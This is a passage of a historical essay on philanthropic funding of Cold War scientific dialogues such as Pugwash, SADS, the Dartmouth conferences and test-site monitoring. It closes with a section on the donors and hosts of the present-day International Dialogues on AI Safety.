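The group relied on smaller donors and on its host, the Academy. From 1964 the Reynolds Foundation and the Stern fund each pledged $5,000 a year for four years. The Academy gave $10,000 in May 1964, another $5,000 for the 1965 conference and almost $10,000 in March 1966. With the possible exception of Ford, no foundation appears to have given as much in those two years. The Academy, which until then had mainly housed the American committee, had become one of its chief funders.

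Participants gave very little. In 1965 seventeen of them gave $25 each, a total of $425, while an outside donor, W. H. Rayner, gave $4,000. Anne Eaton gave $500 in 1963, after the committee had decided to stop taking money from her husband, Cyrus. But in 1967 John Voss, the Academy's executive officer, asked Cyrus Eaton for $10,000 towards that year's conference in Ronneby, Sweden. Voss had wondered whether Eaton was one of the "untouchables", but evidently decided that the group could not afford to rule him out.

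Between April 1963 and May 1964 the American group spent about $17,700, of which $11,000 went on travel. Sending people to a single conference in Udaipur, India, cost $6,300. The other regular expense was the international office in London, which Rotblat ran and every national group had to help support. Donors would sometimes pay for a flight to a particular conference, but few offered the general funding an office needs. In 1964 the Americans hoped to send the office $8,000 but managed only $3,900.

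The Soviet Academy of Sciences also contributed to the London office, giving $3,000 in Western currency and a credit for 5,000 roubles. Feld noted that the office could not use most of the roubles. The Soviet contribution in money that Rotblat could spend was therefore not far below the American one. National groups also paid for their own members' travel, so the Academy or another Soviet body presumably bought the Soviet scientists' tickets. It probably also paid many of the local costs when Moscow hosted, but no Soviet accounts are available to compare with Feld's.

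Some American government money may have reached Pugwash in these years. In February 1965 a British Foreign Office official noted that the US State Department had considered cutting off funds for the conferences if they kept producing anti-Western statements. The official did not specify the amount of funding.

### What Ford paid for instead

In autumn 1960, after refusing to fund Pugwash and before making its grant for Stowe, Ford paid for a different kind of meeting. Ten Soviet guests and a similar number of Americans met at Dartmouth College in Hanover, New Hampshire, from 28 October to 4 November. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *U.S.-Soviet Amity in Hanover* (1960) reports that Ford covered the American side's participation and the costs of the meeting, but gives no sum. Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, arranged the meeting. Shepard Stone, a Dartmouth graduate who directed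 Ford's international affairs programme, sat on the six-member planning committee, and his deputy, Waldemar Nielsen, took part in the discussions.

The Dartmouth meeting was not mainly for scientists. A playwright, Alexandr Korneichuk, led the Soviet group, which included a composer, a film director and the general secretary of the Soviet Baptists. The Americans included the former ambassador George Kennan, the choreographer Agnes de Mille and the economic historian Walt Rostow. They discussed aid to new nations, the psychology of peace, arms control, how to organise a lasting peace and the citizen's part in foreign policy. At least one participant, the engineer Jerome Wiesner, also attended the Pugwash conference in Moscow, a few weeks after he was at Dartmouth in the autumn. He had warned the Pugwash committee about Eaton that September. Ford therefore did not object to paying for a Pugwash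 scientist to meet Russians.

Ford also paid for the Soviet-American Disarmament Study (SADS), an American Academy project much closer to Pugwash in subject, in which American arms control specialists met Soviet counterparts. Richard Leghorn, who had also been at Dartmouth, tried to organise it in 1961, and Donald Brennan took over in 1962. Doty became chairman in 1963, the year Ford began to pay. The idea for SADS may well have come out of a Pugwash meeting that Ford had helped to fund, since the committee's chronological file starts with a folder on "COSWA VII", the Americans' name for the first of the two Stowe conferences.

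Ford first funded the committee in 1963, although 1973 also appears in the literature. The guide to the committee's papers, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *RG XXI-B*, gives the 1963 date and lists a report to Ford dated 15 May 1964, followed by others through the rest of the decade. The folders for 1973 concern a renewal of the grant, when Doty was also seeking Ford's money for one of the university centres that the foundation was beginning to fund. A writer who came across the renewal first could easily have mistaken it for the original grant.

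The guide is less reliable on the meetings. It describes a two-week session in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964 and a follow-up in Moscow on 29 March 1965. But on 25 April 1965 the Americans were still meeting to prepare for Moscow, and a memo about such preparations is dated 29 March. The follow-up may have taken place later than the guide's history says, or not at all. The history also omits a Moscow meeting at the end of December 1967, although the files contain a full record of it. Ford's grant clearly paid for a continuing programme. Besides the Soviet talks, the committee met Europeans in 1965 and 1966 and Indians in 1966 and 1968. The grant was extended several times, and the committee held its last Soviet meeting in August 1975. The files include financial reports for 1964 to 1974, but the guide gives no totals, so the cost of SADS remains unknown.

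Academic exchanges received far more money. Between 1953 and 1974, Ford gave almost $7 million to the Inter-University Committee and its successor, IREX, for exchanges of American and Soviet scholars. *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* puts the State Department's contribution over the same period at somewhat less than $5 million. Ford's contribution averaged about $320,000 a year, or sixteen times the most it is known to have given Pugwash in a year.

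The State Department had negotiated the agreement for these exchanges but was slow to fund them. It gave $10,500 in 1958–59, about 4 per cent of the committee's budget, and its share did not reach a third until the early 1960s. Ford's early money let universities build a programme before the government was ready to support it properly.

### Who attended, who chose them and how much the public heard

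A preference for small, discreet groups close to government does not fully explain Ford's choices, which differed from Pugwash only partly in these respects.

| | Americans who took part | Who chose them | What became public | Ford's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash | Mostly scientists | Scientists on the American and international committees | Statements after conferences | Refused in early 1960; Stowe in 1961; regular help from 1965–66 |
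| Dartmouth, 1960 | Writers, scholars, businessmen, a former ambassador | Planning group with a Ford officer on it | A short joint statement | American side and meeting costs |
| SADS | Arms control specialists | Apparently Doty's committee at the Academy | Very little; talks off the record | From 1963 until about 1975 |
| Academic exchanges | University scholars | The universities' own committee | Not a conference | Almost $7 million, 1953–74 |

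Discretion fits the funding pattern well. At Dartmouth the discussions were private, reporters wrote no stories during the week, and in their joint statement the participants said little more than that such meetings were useful and that there should be another. SADS kept its first session off the record. Before its 1966 meeting in New Delhi the committee drafted a "stand-by statement", presumably in case the press found out. Pugwash talks were also private, but the conferences usually ended with a public statement on policy, which got the American group into trouble. After the 1964 conference in Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, the Continuing Committee announced that one working group had unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's ambassador for Soviet affairs, told Feld that the conference had endorsed Soviet policies. A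 foundation that paid for such a meeting would have shared the blame for a statement it had not seen beforehand.

SADS, the Dartmouth conferences and Pugwash all had close ties to government, so those ties only partly explain why Ford funded the first two rather than Pugwash. SADS members went to Washington for briefings before they met Europeans and Indians in 1966, and the State Department gave them documents on the Middle East in 1971. The Dartmouth organisers worked out their plans with the State Department and met under an official exchange programme. Wiesner reported to the State Department after the Pugwash conference in Moscow in 1960, before he became Kennedy's science adviser, and Kennedy sent greetings to the Pugwash conferences. Doty also took part in Pugwash. Ford could have supported much the same scientists, with much the same access to Washington, by funding Pugwash.

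The university exchanges show that Ford also valued some distance from officials. The Inter-University Committee never let the government see an application, and in 1957 it ruled strong candidates from the RAND Corporation ineligible because of RAND's government links. It did keep the State Department informed, and sent the American and Soviet embassies copies of its letters to the Soviet ministry. Ford seems to have been comfortable with officials knowing about the exchanges but not choosing the participants.

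Pugwash differed from the other meetings more clearly in who made the decisions. A Ford officer helped plan Dartmouth. Doty, whom Ford had reportedly wanted to head the American Pugwash group, ran SADS, and American academics ran the exchanges. At Pugwash, an international committee with Soviet members had the final say, and neither Ford nor the State Department had much influence over the programme or the closing statement. This difference would also explain why Ford was relaxed about Cousins, who had helped found the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy and was as much a political campaigner as anyone at Pugwash. Ford's officers knew him and attended the meetings with him.

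Size probably mattered least. The first Pugwash conference had been about as small as the meeting at Dartmouth.

### Ford's return to Pugwash

Ford began to give the American Pugwash group substantial help in 1965 and 1966. It gave some of it indirectly, through grants of $2,000 via the American Academy and $2,500 via the National Academy of Sciences. Another $2,000 came from what Rubinson calls Ford's "International Studies of Arms Control". That is almost exactly the official name of the SADS committee, so a little of the SADS money probably went to Pugwash.

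Ford's direct support reached about $20,000 a year "at one point", probably at the end of the decade rather than the middle. In September 1968 Frank Long, a Cornell chemist in both groups, wrote to Feld about asking Ford to support Pugwash; the letter is in the SADS files. It would be odd for Long to discuss such a request if Ford had already been giving $20,000 a year in 1966. In January 1970 Feld reported having $20,000 from Ford, and by 1972 he was worrying about the end of the grant.

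The timing suggests that Ford did not take its lead from Washington. In April 1965, after a conference in Venice, Thompson warned Feld that the government would probably lose sympathy with the meetings unless their statements became more balanced. President Johnson had already stopped sending greetings. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had turned down Doty and Wiesner's request for one in 1964 and told them that Pugwash could do without the "banality" of another official blessing. Bundy became president of the Ford Foundation in 1966, and Ford continued to support Pugwash under him. He may never have objected to the conferences themselves. When he refused the greeting, Johnson was facing an election, and one of Johnson's officials feared criticism from Congress.

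The scientists still expected foundations to follow the government. In 1966 an MIT colleague of Feld's proposed a study group of American and Chinese scientists. Feld liked the idea but thought official opposition would block it and rule out money from Ford or Rockefeller. Contact with China was much more difficult than contact with the Soviet Union at the time, so he may have been right about that proposal even if Ford was willing to annoy the State Department over Pugwash.

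A simpler explanation for Ford's return is that its original objections had lost their force. Eaton was no longer a regular sponsor, and anyone who saw Feld's accounts would have known that Eaton wasn't paying. The American group was also based at the Academy, a respectable institution that was already handling Ford's money for SADS. Ford could now support Pugwash through people and an institution it had worked with for several years.

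The two programmes had also become hard to separate. As it became easier for Soviet scientists to attend Pugwash, the SADS committee decided after its early meetings to leave most American–Soviet discussion to Pugwash for the next few years. When regular bilateral talks resumed in 1969, the committee met the Russians in Moscow on 30 October, the day after a Pugwash conference ended in Sochi. This saved fares and let the Americans talk openly in Sochi and then more privately in Moscow. In a memo preserved in *Nineteenth Conference, Sochi, USSR, 1969 February-1971 January*, Feld told his colleagues at the Academy that Pugwash's executive committee had worked out the Sochi agenda in Moscow the week before.

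## What did Ford, Carnegie and MacArthur fund from the 1970s to the end of the Cold War?

Most of the Americans who ran Pugwash and SADS in 1969 belonged to the generation that came to arms control through the Second World War. Paul Doty, who chaired SADS, and McGeorge Bundy, the president of the Ford Foundation, worried that nobody was ready to replace them. More conferences would not solve that problem, so in March 1973 Ford's board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on international security and arms control. Carnegie and MacArthur took a similar approach in the 1980s. They still paid for meetings with Soviet scientists, but often through institutions they also supported in other ways.

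### Ford's university centres

Harvard received $3 million, two-thirds of the appropriation, and Cornell received $400,000 over five years. MIT and the Graduate Institute of International Studies in Geneva also received early grants, and Stanford received one soon after. Stanford's *Third Interim Report to the Ford Foundation* covers the year to February 1977. If the reports were annual, Ford began supporting Stanford's arms control programme around March 1974.

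Bundy made the programme a personal priority and bypassed most of Ford's usual procedures, though he did convene a panel of consultants, and the board acted on its report. According to a story told at the Harvard centre, he and Doty sketched the idea on a napkin over a pitcher of martinis at a summer arms control meeting in Aspen, Colorado. Steven Miller, who wrote an account of the centre's founding, thinks the story might be true.

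The largest grant went to Harvard, where Bundy had been a dean before he went to Washington. Doty was still a reasonable choice, because he had spent ten years dealing with the leaders of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which few other Americans had done. Bundy's views had changed since he served in the Kennedy administration, when he opposed the physicist Leo Szilard's proposal for informal contacts with Soviet scientists.

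The new centres were connected to the dialogues mainly through the people who ran them. Doty directed Harvard's centre and continued to chair SADS until 1975. Frank Long, another SADS member, had founded Cornell's Peace Studies Program in 1970, three years before Ford's money arrived. The SADS papers include files from 1973–74 on a "Program for Science and International Affairs", which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes as an attempt to continue the project at the Academy. Harvard's centre began under the same name, so Doty may have first considered basing it at the Academy.

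Harvard supported eleven graduate and postdoctoral fellows in 1973–74, and a year later it had twenty-one research fellows and four directing staff. In 1977 Ford promised another $4 million for a permanent centre at the Kennedy School of Government, as The Harvard Crimson's *$4 Million Granted to Kennedy School* reported. Young physicists could now live on a fellowship while they learned about missiles and treaties, which no conference grant had allowed them to do.

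By 1977 Ford had promised Doty's centre a total of $7 million but no longer funded the dialogue that Doty used to chair.

### MacArthur under Ruth Adams

The MacArthur Foundation in Chicago started its programme in 1984 and soon outspent the older foundations. It planned to spend $25 million over three years. *MacArthur doubles the money for research on arms control* (Physics Today, June 1985) estimated that this roughly doubled foundations' annual spending on international security, which implies an earlier total of about $8 million a year.

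Ruth Adams, the programme's first director, distributed $133 million to 655 recipients in seven years, or about $200,000 each. The annual average of about $19 million was more than twice the rate MacArthur had announced. Adams had joined the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1953, worked closely with Eugene Rabinowitch and later edited the magazine. She had also helped to run the first Pugwash conference, and probably knew more than most foundation officers about what such meetings needed. In *Reflections 1957-2003*, she described her role at the conference as "kind of the administrator-coordinator" and added that women often filled such positions at the time.

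But she did not spend the money mainly on meetings. Her recipients included Harvard, Cornell and Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, and she encouraged anthropologists, sociologists and literary scholars to work on security. One early grant gave Harvard $750,000 over three years. The Harvard Crimson's *International Studies Gets Funding Lift* lists $300,000 for graduate research, $300,000 for a society of fellows and $150,000 for a journal.

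Her opinion of arms control may partly explain this breadth, since it gave her good reason to fund people outside the usual circle of physicists and negotiators. In a 1995 interview she said that arms control had never been disarmament, and that it had made nuclear weapons more acceptable because governments seemed able to control them a little. She thought the negotiations had become a culture of their own.

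### Carnegie under David Hamburg

David Hamburg, a psychiatrist, became president of the Carnegie Corporation of New York in 1982 and made preventing nuclear war one of its main programmes. Carnegie first made a few large grants to universities and research institutes, then added projects to educate the public.

| Recipient | Amount | Term | Contact with Soviet scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's arms control centre | $1,350,000 | Three years | Not a stated purpose |
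| RAND Corporation, for research on crises | $1,000,000 | Two years | Not a stated purpose |
| National Academy of Sciences, behavioural science committee | $421,000 | Two years | One of several purposes |
| Aspen Institute, workshops for members of Congress | $300,000 | Until 1989 | Not a stated purpose |
| Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) | $250,000 | One year | The main purpose |
| Pugwash, workshop on accidental nuclear war | $25,000 | One workshop | Likely, given Pugwash's membership |

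Stanford received 54 times as much as Pugwash. The Pugwash money came from Carnegie's discretionary grants, which appear to have had a ceiling of $25,000. Carnegie would pay for a particular Pugwash workshop, but it gave multi-year support to American institutions with their own staff and research programmes. The MacArthur Foundation also funded the behavioural science committee. Its page of grant records, *National Research Council, Commission on Behavioral and Social Sciences and Education*, lists $450,000 for the committee in 1989.

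Hamburg took part in the work as well as paying for it, most visibly in the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped the former Soviet republics secure and dismantle their weapons. Carnegie funded the Cooperative Security Consortium. Amir Pasic writes in *Foundations in Security*, a survey for the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, that the consortium brought scholars and policy analysts together to design military policies based on collaboration between countries. Its leading members included Ashton Carter of Harvard, William Perry of Stanford and John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution. In November 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, Hamburg and the three met the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter described a Harvard study of what might happen to the Soviet nuclear arsenal, and Congress passed the senators' bill before the end of the month.

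The group could move quickly because foundations had been supporting its members' institutions for years. Ford had set up Carter's centre, and both Ford and Carnegie had supported arms control work at Stanford. MacArthur says its own grantees also helped develop the ideas behind the programme, in an announcement NonProfit PRO reproduced as *MacArthur Foundation Commits $68 Million to Support Regional Cooperation for Peace*.

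### Kettering and the Dartmouth Conference

The Kettering Foundation, an operating foundation in Dayton, Ohio, ran a dialogue itself. It took over organising the Dartmouth conferences around 1969 or 1970. Harold Saunders, a former diplomat who led the American side, gives the date as 1970 in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Harold Saunders (Dartmouth Group), 1992*.

The full conference met every eighteen months to two years. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Off the record* (1984) describes the fourteenth, held in Hanover that May with eighteen American and twelve Soviet participants. Norman Cousins was still the American chairman. Reporters could not attend and the participants issued no statement, but Kettering published the substance of the discussions some time after each conference.

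In 1981 the participants discussed why détente had failed. Their answers concerned arms and regional wars, so they set up a task force on each. Saunders and the Soviet scholar Yevgeny Primakov, later Russia's prime minister, chaired the one on regional conflicts, which met about every six months. Saunders banned conference papers because he thought people stopped listening while they waited to read their own. One person from each side could introduce a subject for about ten minutes, and after that nobody spoke for more than four or five minutes. Primakov wanted each meeting to start where the last one had ended.

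That was easier with a foundation that ran the conferences than with one that had to approve each new grant. Kettering's staff could plan several meetings ahead, but this also made the dialogue depend on one foundation's continued interest. Neither account gives the cost.

### The National Academy committee

Two committees have used the initials CISAC. The first was SADS, a committee of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences whose official name was the Committee on International Studies of Arms Control. The second is the Committee on International Security and Arms Control, which the National Academy of Sciences in Washington created in 1980.

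The physicist Richard Garwin, who belonged to both SADS and the new committee, called the committee a direct successor to SADS. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025), he recalled that the American Academy could no longer support SADS, "but we had an angel who would support" the new committee. He did not name the donor. Doty helped found the new committee, so its leadership was much the same, but Americans had gone almost six years without a formal meeting of this kind.

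The committee first met its Soviet counterparts in Moscow in June 1981 and had held seven meetings by June 1985. They met twice a year only in 1982 and 1983, although Frank Press, the National Academy's president, wrote that the meetings always took place twice a year. The seven meetings lasted 24 days in all and covered missile defence, weapons in space and the stability of nuclear forces. The two sides agreed to publish nothing. The Americans informed their government before and after each meeting.

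By the mid-1980s, seven foundations were funding the committee. *Nuclear Arms Control* (National Academy of Sciences, 1985), the committee's book, acknowledges special grants from MacArthur and other grants from Carnegie, Hewlett, Mellon, Rockefeller and the smaller Culpeper and Lounsbery foundations. It also lists Hamburg, Carnegie's president, as a committee member, so he was helping to direct a project that Carnegie paid for, much as a Ford officer had helped to plan the first Dartmouth conference. But Carnegie probably had less power over the committee than Ford once had over SADS, because six other foundations were also contributing.

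The National Academy of Sciences' *Grant Proposal to the W. Alton Jones Foundation*, from the winter of 1985–86, gives the cost of running the whole committee as about $366,200 a year. It asks for a further $59,000 a year for three years to start separate talks on biological weapons, and includes this budget for the first year.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Moscow meeting, eight Americans at $3,000 | $24,000 |
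| Washington meeting, eight Americans at $1,000 and eight Soviet guests at $500 | $12,000 |
| Planning meetings, sixteen domestic trips at $400 | $6,400 |
| A tenth of the time of one staff associate and one secretary, with benefits | $6,060 |
| Printing, telephone, books and similar costs | $1,300 |
| Management, office space and administration | $9,190 |
| Total | $58,950 |

Travel accounts for 72 per cent of this. The experts received no fees, and the budget has no line for interpreters. The allowance of $500 for each Soviet guest can hardly have covered flights, so the Soviet Academy presumably paid for those. The new talks were cheap because the committee already existed. Its staff could spend a tenth of their time on the talks, and its members already knew the people they would deal with in Moscow.

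The scientists raised the subject of biological weapons themselves. In June 1985 Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel prize-winning geneticist on the committee, gave the Soviet group a short tutorial on it. The two sides then discussed a suspicious incident at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and the danger that other countries would acquire such weapons. Neither group knew enough to go much further, so they agreed informally to set up panels of experts. The Americans consulted outside specialists that October and then looked for a donor. It is unclear whether Jones agreed to pay.

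MacArthur may have given the National Academy of Sciences' Committee on International Security and Arms Control more during the Cold War than its grant records show. The foundation's page for the committee lists only $20,000 before 1992, for a 1986 meeting with European scientists, and then $400,000 over two years for general operations in 1992. But MacArthur also gave the Academy as a whole $3 million in 1984 for work with Soviet and Chinese colleagues. Some of that money may have reached the committee, which thanks MacArthur in its book for special grants by the end of that year.

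The terms of that grant were unusually generous. The National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004) reports that MacArthur paid all ten years of funding at the start. The National Academy invested the money, and the earnings raised the total to more than $5 million. MacArthur had no renewal to withhold for a decade, so the grant worked much like a temporary endowment. Most of it went on the Soviet programme, which by the late 1980s included workshops on energy, ecology and economic reform. Over the same period the National Science Foundation, a government agency, gave around $400,000 a year, mainly for exchanges of individual scientists. MacArthur's money let the National Academy try new kinds of work alongside those exchanges.

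Other grants were smaller and more restricted. The Mellon Foundation's grant record, *National Academy of Sciences*, lists $150,000 in March 1986, spread over three years and shared between the committee and an unrelated programme on research policy. Even if the committee had received all of it, the grant would have covered only about a seventh of its costs each year.

### Monitoring the nuclear test sites

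The most expensive exchange of the period began with Thomas Cochran, a physicist at NRDC, an American environmental group. In the early 1980s he considered having a private organisation monitor the American test site in Nevada. He expected donors to find this too one-sided, so he decided to include the Soviet test site as well.

Outside monitors had trouble telling small underground explosions from earthquakes, which had helped block a complete test ban since the 1950s. Seismometers close to the test sites could reduce the problem. In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet testing and invited the United States to do the same. Early in 1986 Cochran wrote to both governments to ask for access, but the Soviet foreign ministry rejected his plan. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists advised him to try the Soviet Academy instead.

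The Academy's vice president, Yevgeny Velikhov, was already leading the Soviet side in the National Academy committee's talks. In May 1986 he held a workshop in Moscow to compare three monitoring plans. In *Arms Control Physics*, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel recalls that one plan, from an international group of legislators, would have required the Reagan administration to join the moratorium. Another, from a scientist at the US Geological Survey, also needed American government support. NRDC could commit immediately and promised to raise the American share of the money. The final design borrowed from all three plans, but NRDC ran the project.

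The agreement the two organisations signed on 28 May 1986 provided for three stations around each country's main test site. American seismologists took twenty tons of equipment to Kazakhstan and were recording there by July. The Soviet Academy built the three permanent stations in Kazakhstan. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) puts the American group's first-year cost at $2.4 million, more than it had ever spent on a single initiative. That sum would have funded the National Academy committee for more than six years.

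*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (1987) lists the main donors as MacArthur, Carnegie, the Ploughshares Fund, the W. Alton Jones Foundation, the J. M. Kaplan Fund, the Columbia Foundation and one anonymous donor, but does not include the amount each gave. Carnegie's $250,000 renewal in 1987 equaled about a tenth of the first year's cost, so the project needed several large donors. MacArthur, Carnegie and Jones were by then among the main American funders of security research, and NRDC could approach them with a signed agreement.

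Private money let NRDC start the project without the American government, but it still needed the government's permission to bring Soviet seismologists to the Nevada sites. Officials held up the seismologists' visas and would allow the visit only if they also watched an American test and a demonstration of the government's preferred measuring device. The Soviet side declined. NRDC planned to install the stations anyway and send their data to California. Its staff often consulted the State Department and met Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official who had criticised the project in public. NRDC said it would gladly hand the project over to the government.

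The National Academy committee kept its talks private, but NRDC planned to publicize its work. Its staff briefed members of Congress, toured newspapers and radio stations, and spoke at universities. Donors funded both a scientific experiment and a campaign to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. Combining the two worked for a single project with a clear purpose, but the committee would have found it hard to keep its Soviet partners talking frankly amid such publicity.

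The experiment was seriously limited because the Soviet government did not let the American team record during nuclear tests. When Soviet testing resumed in 1987, the team could therefore collect only background data and signals from earthquakes and chemical explosions, which were still useful for designing a monitoring network. Physics Today reported that after chemical explosions that September, the Soviet side became interested in five more stations, each over 1,000 kilometres away, and the Americans drew up a plan and a budget for them.

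### Money for Soviet science

Velikhov's next venture was the International Foundation for the Survival and Development of Humanity, which Soviet and Western scientists decided to launch at a forum he organised in Moscow in February 1987. According to a press report quoted in SourceWatch's *International Foundation for the Survival and Development of Humanity*, the foundation would take Soviet money only from private citizens and groups. That rule was hard to apply because the state controlled nearly every organisation in the country.

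Hamburg agreed to advise the new foundation but would not join its board. Carnegie was about as cautious as Ford had been in 1960, and held back its money until it could be sure that nobody would use the foundation for propaganda. The Ploughshares Fund and members of the Rockefeller family paid some of the first costs. The oil executive Armand Hammer sat on the board and gave $1 million, part of which paid for a headquarters. He was a patron rather like Cyrus Eaton, having done business with Soviet leaders since the 1920s.

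Meanwhile the National Academy was losing one of its main advantages with donors. For years it had been almost the only way for American scientists to reach some parts of Soviet science. By the late 1980s universities, companies and groups such as NRDC could make their own agreements with Soviet institutes, and they competed with the Academy for the same grants.

After the Soviet Union collapsed at the end of 1991, its scientists needed money more urgently than invitations to meetings, because inflation had destroyed their salaries. Many were leaving research or emigrating. In December 1992 the financier George Soros committed $100 million to a new International Science Foundation. It first gave emergency grants of $500 each to more than 25,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union, then larger research grants through competitions with outside reviewers.

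Soros provided three-quarters as much as Adams had distributed in seven years, and his foundation divided it among far more people. To qualify for an emergency grant, a scientist needed three recent articles in leading journals. Applicants did not need to attend a meeting, have American contacts or hold a view on arms control.

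## Who pays for AI safety dialogues today?

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn and the Packard Foundation have together given or promised about $2.7 million to the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and to the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues. Ford, Carnegie and MacArthur, which paid for much of the contact between American and Soviet scientists, are not among the published donors to IDAIS.

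### From sponsored project to charity

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk worked with FAR.AI on the first meeting in October 2023 and then founded the Safe AI Forum to continue the series. FAR.AI, as the Forum's fiscal sponsor, at first received grants on the Forum's behalf.

FAR.AI has published different dates for the end of this arrangement. Its page on the dialogues, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, puts the separation in the second half of 2024. But its *2024 Year in Review* (2024) still describes the Forum's team as fiscally sponsored, and FAR.AI did not announce that the move was complete until 1 May 2025. In 2024 one of Tallinn's grants went to the new charity, the "Safe Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute", while another was to go through FAR.AI, so the charity probably existed by late 2024 but needed some months to take over its own work. That fits *Safe AI Forum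 Spins Out From FAR.AI*, which reports that the two teams began the transfer only after the Forum had obtained its tax exemption.

A sponsored project doesn't file its own tax return, so the Forum's early income is included in FAR.AI's accounts. FAR.AI posts its returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024 on a page called *We are committed to transparency*. The Forum's first full year of independence was 2025, and an American charity that asks for an extension can file for that year as late as November 2026. A return would show the Forum's total income and spending, which would give a much better idea of what the dialogues cost. It would probably not identify the donors, because American public charities are allowed to leave donors' names out of the copy they release.

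### The published grants

| Donor | Date and term | Amount | Recipient and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Two grants, by 2025 | $1,167,513 in total | Safe AI Forum |
| Jaan Tallinn, at his own initiative | 2024 | $500,000 | The new charity, for general support of IDAIS |
| Jaan Tallinn, through a grant round | Second half of 2024 | $580,000 recommended | FAR.AI, for general support of the Safe AI Forum |
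| Packard Foundation | 2025, twelve months | $300,000 | The new charity, for IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation | 2026, twelve months | $150,000 | The new charity, for core support of IDAIS |

Open Philanthropy supplied 43 per cent of this total, Tallinn 40 per cent and Packard 17 per cent. The $580,000 is the least certain entry, because the fund that published it warns that some recommendations may never become grants. Without it, the total falls to about $2.1 million and Open Philanthropy's share rises to 55 per cent.

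Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has two different ways of choosing recipients. The $500,000 came from a small committee. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *initiative committee*, Tallinn discusses possible grants with two advisers, Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad, and with two to five anonymous voters, who can approve or reject each one. The committee does not take applications but approaches organisations it would like to support, so it presumably approached IDAIS. Bernard Feld, by contrast, had to write to foundations himself to raise money for the American Pugwash group.

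The larger sum came from a competition, which Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes. Twelve evaluators each estimated how much good an extra dollar to each applicant would do at different grant sizes. Tallinn then estimated in the same way how much he valued deferring to each evaluator. Software combined the two sets of estimates into suggested grants, which Tallinn could adjust before they became final.

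The Forum's $580,000 was the sixth-largest recommendation on the published list, in a round worth about $19 million. The six evaluators on the main panel recommended $545,000 of it. Two smaller panels, which looked for projects that would promote freedom or fairness, recommended nothing for the Forum. Each had only a few million dollars to divide, so they may simply have preferred other applicants.

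The following year's round was bigger, at about $34 million, but Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) does not list the Forum. The list includes most, but not necessarily all, of the recommendations, and the Forum may not have applied.

The Packard Foundation's records list the 2025 grant under "Special Initiatives" and the 2026 grant under its programme on democracy, rights and governance. The move from a special budget to a regular programme could mean that Packard expects to keep funding this work, but one twelve-month grant is weak evidence for that.

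The grants with a known year therefore fall from $1,080,000 in 2024 to $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The Forum's income may not have fallen as steeply, because Open Philanthropy's two grants could cover any part of the period and donors often publish grants months after making them.

### Money for the organisations around IDAIS

The Forum's two largest donors also funded its sponsor. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* records an April 2024 grant to FAR.AI of $2,160,000 over three years, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The grant was for general support, so it could have covered some of the staff time that FAR.AI spent on the dialogues. But it would be a mistake to count it as IDAIS income, because it could equally have gone to technical research, which is most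 of what FAR.AI does.

Tallinn's fund recommended $383,000 for FAR.AI in 2024 and $919,000 in 2025. The 2025 sum included a $719,000 matching pledge, which FAR.AI could collect only if other donors gave too. Tallinn also supports several institutions whose members take part in the dialogues. In 2024 he gave $4 million to Mila, the Montreal institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, which was eight times his direct grant to IDAIS that year. The fund also recommended $280,000 in 2024 for a Cambridge programme directed by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who signed the 2025 IDAIS statement.

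No AI company appears among the dialogues' published donors. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did contribute to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, along with several philanthropists, including Tallinn and Packard. That fund, worth more than $10 million, pays for research and dates from October 2023, the month of the first dialogue. FAR.AI does accept consulting fees from AI developers, but it caps them at 10 per cent of its yearly revenue.

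### Hosts

| Meeting | Venue | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 31 October 2023 | Ditchley Park, a country house | Four scientists as convenors, with FAR.AI |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace, a hotel | Safe AI Forum, then part of FAR.AI |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | Safe AI Forum and the Berggruen Institute |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Not stated | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory |
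| London, 17–19 April 2026 | The Royal Society | Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |

The details of the first four meetings come mainly from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, and those of the London meeting from *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a report by Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Neither account names anyone who paid for travel, rooms or meals. A host may save the organizers money by lending a building, as the Berggruen Institute did in Venice, or may contribute little more than its name and list of contacts.

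Some of the London host's money may have come from Tallinn. His 2025 round recommended $311,000 in general support for the host, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University. The group does much else besides IDAIS, so the grant is not evidence that he paid for the meeting, but it is a reason for caution in counting the Initiative as an independent second funder.

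### What the Chinese side contributes

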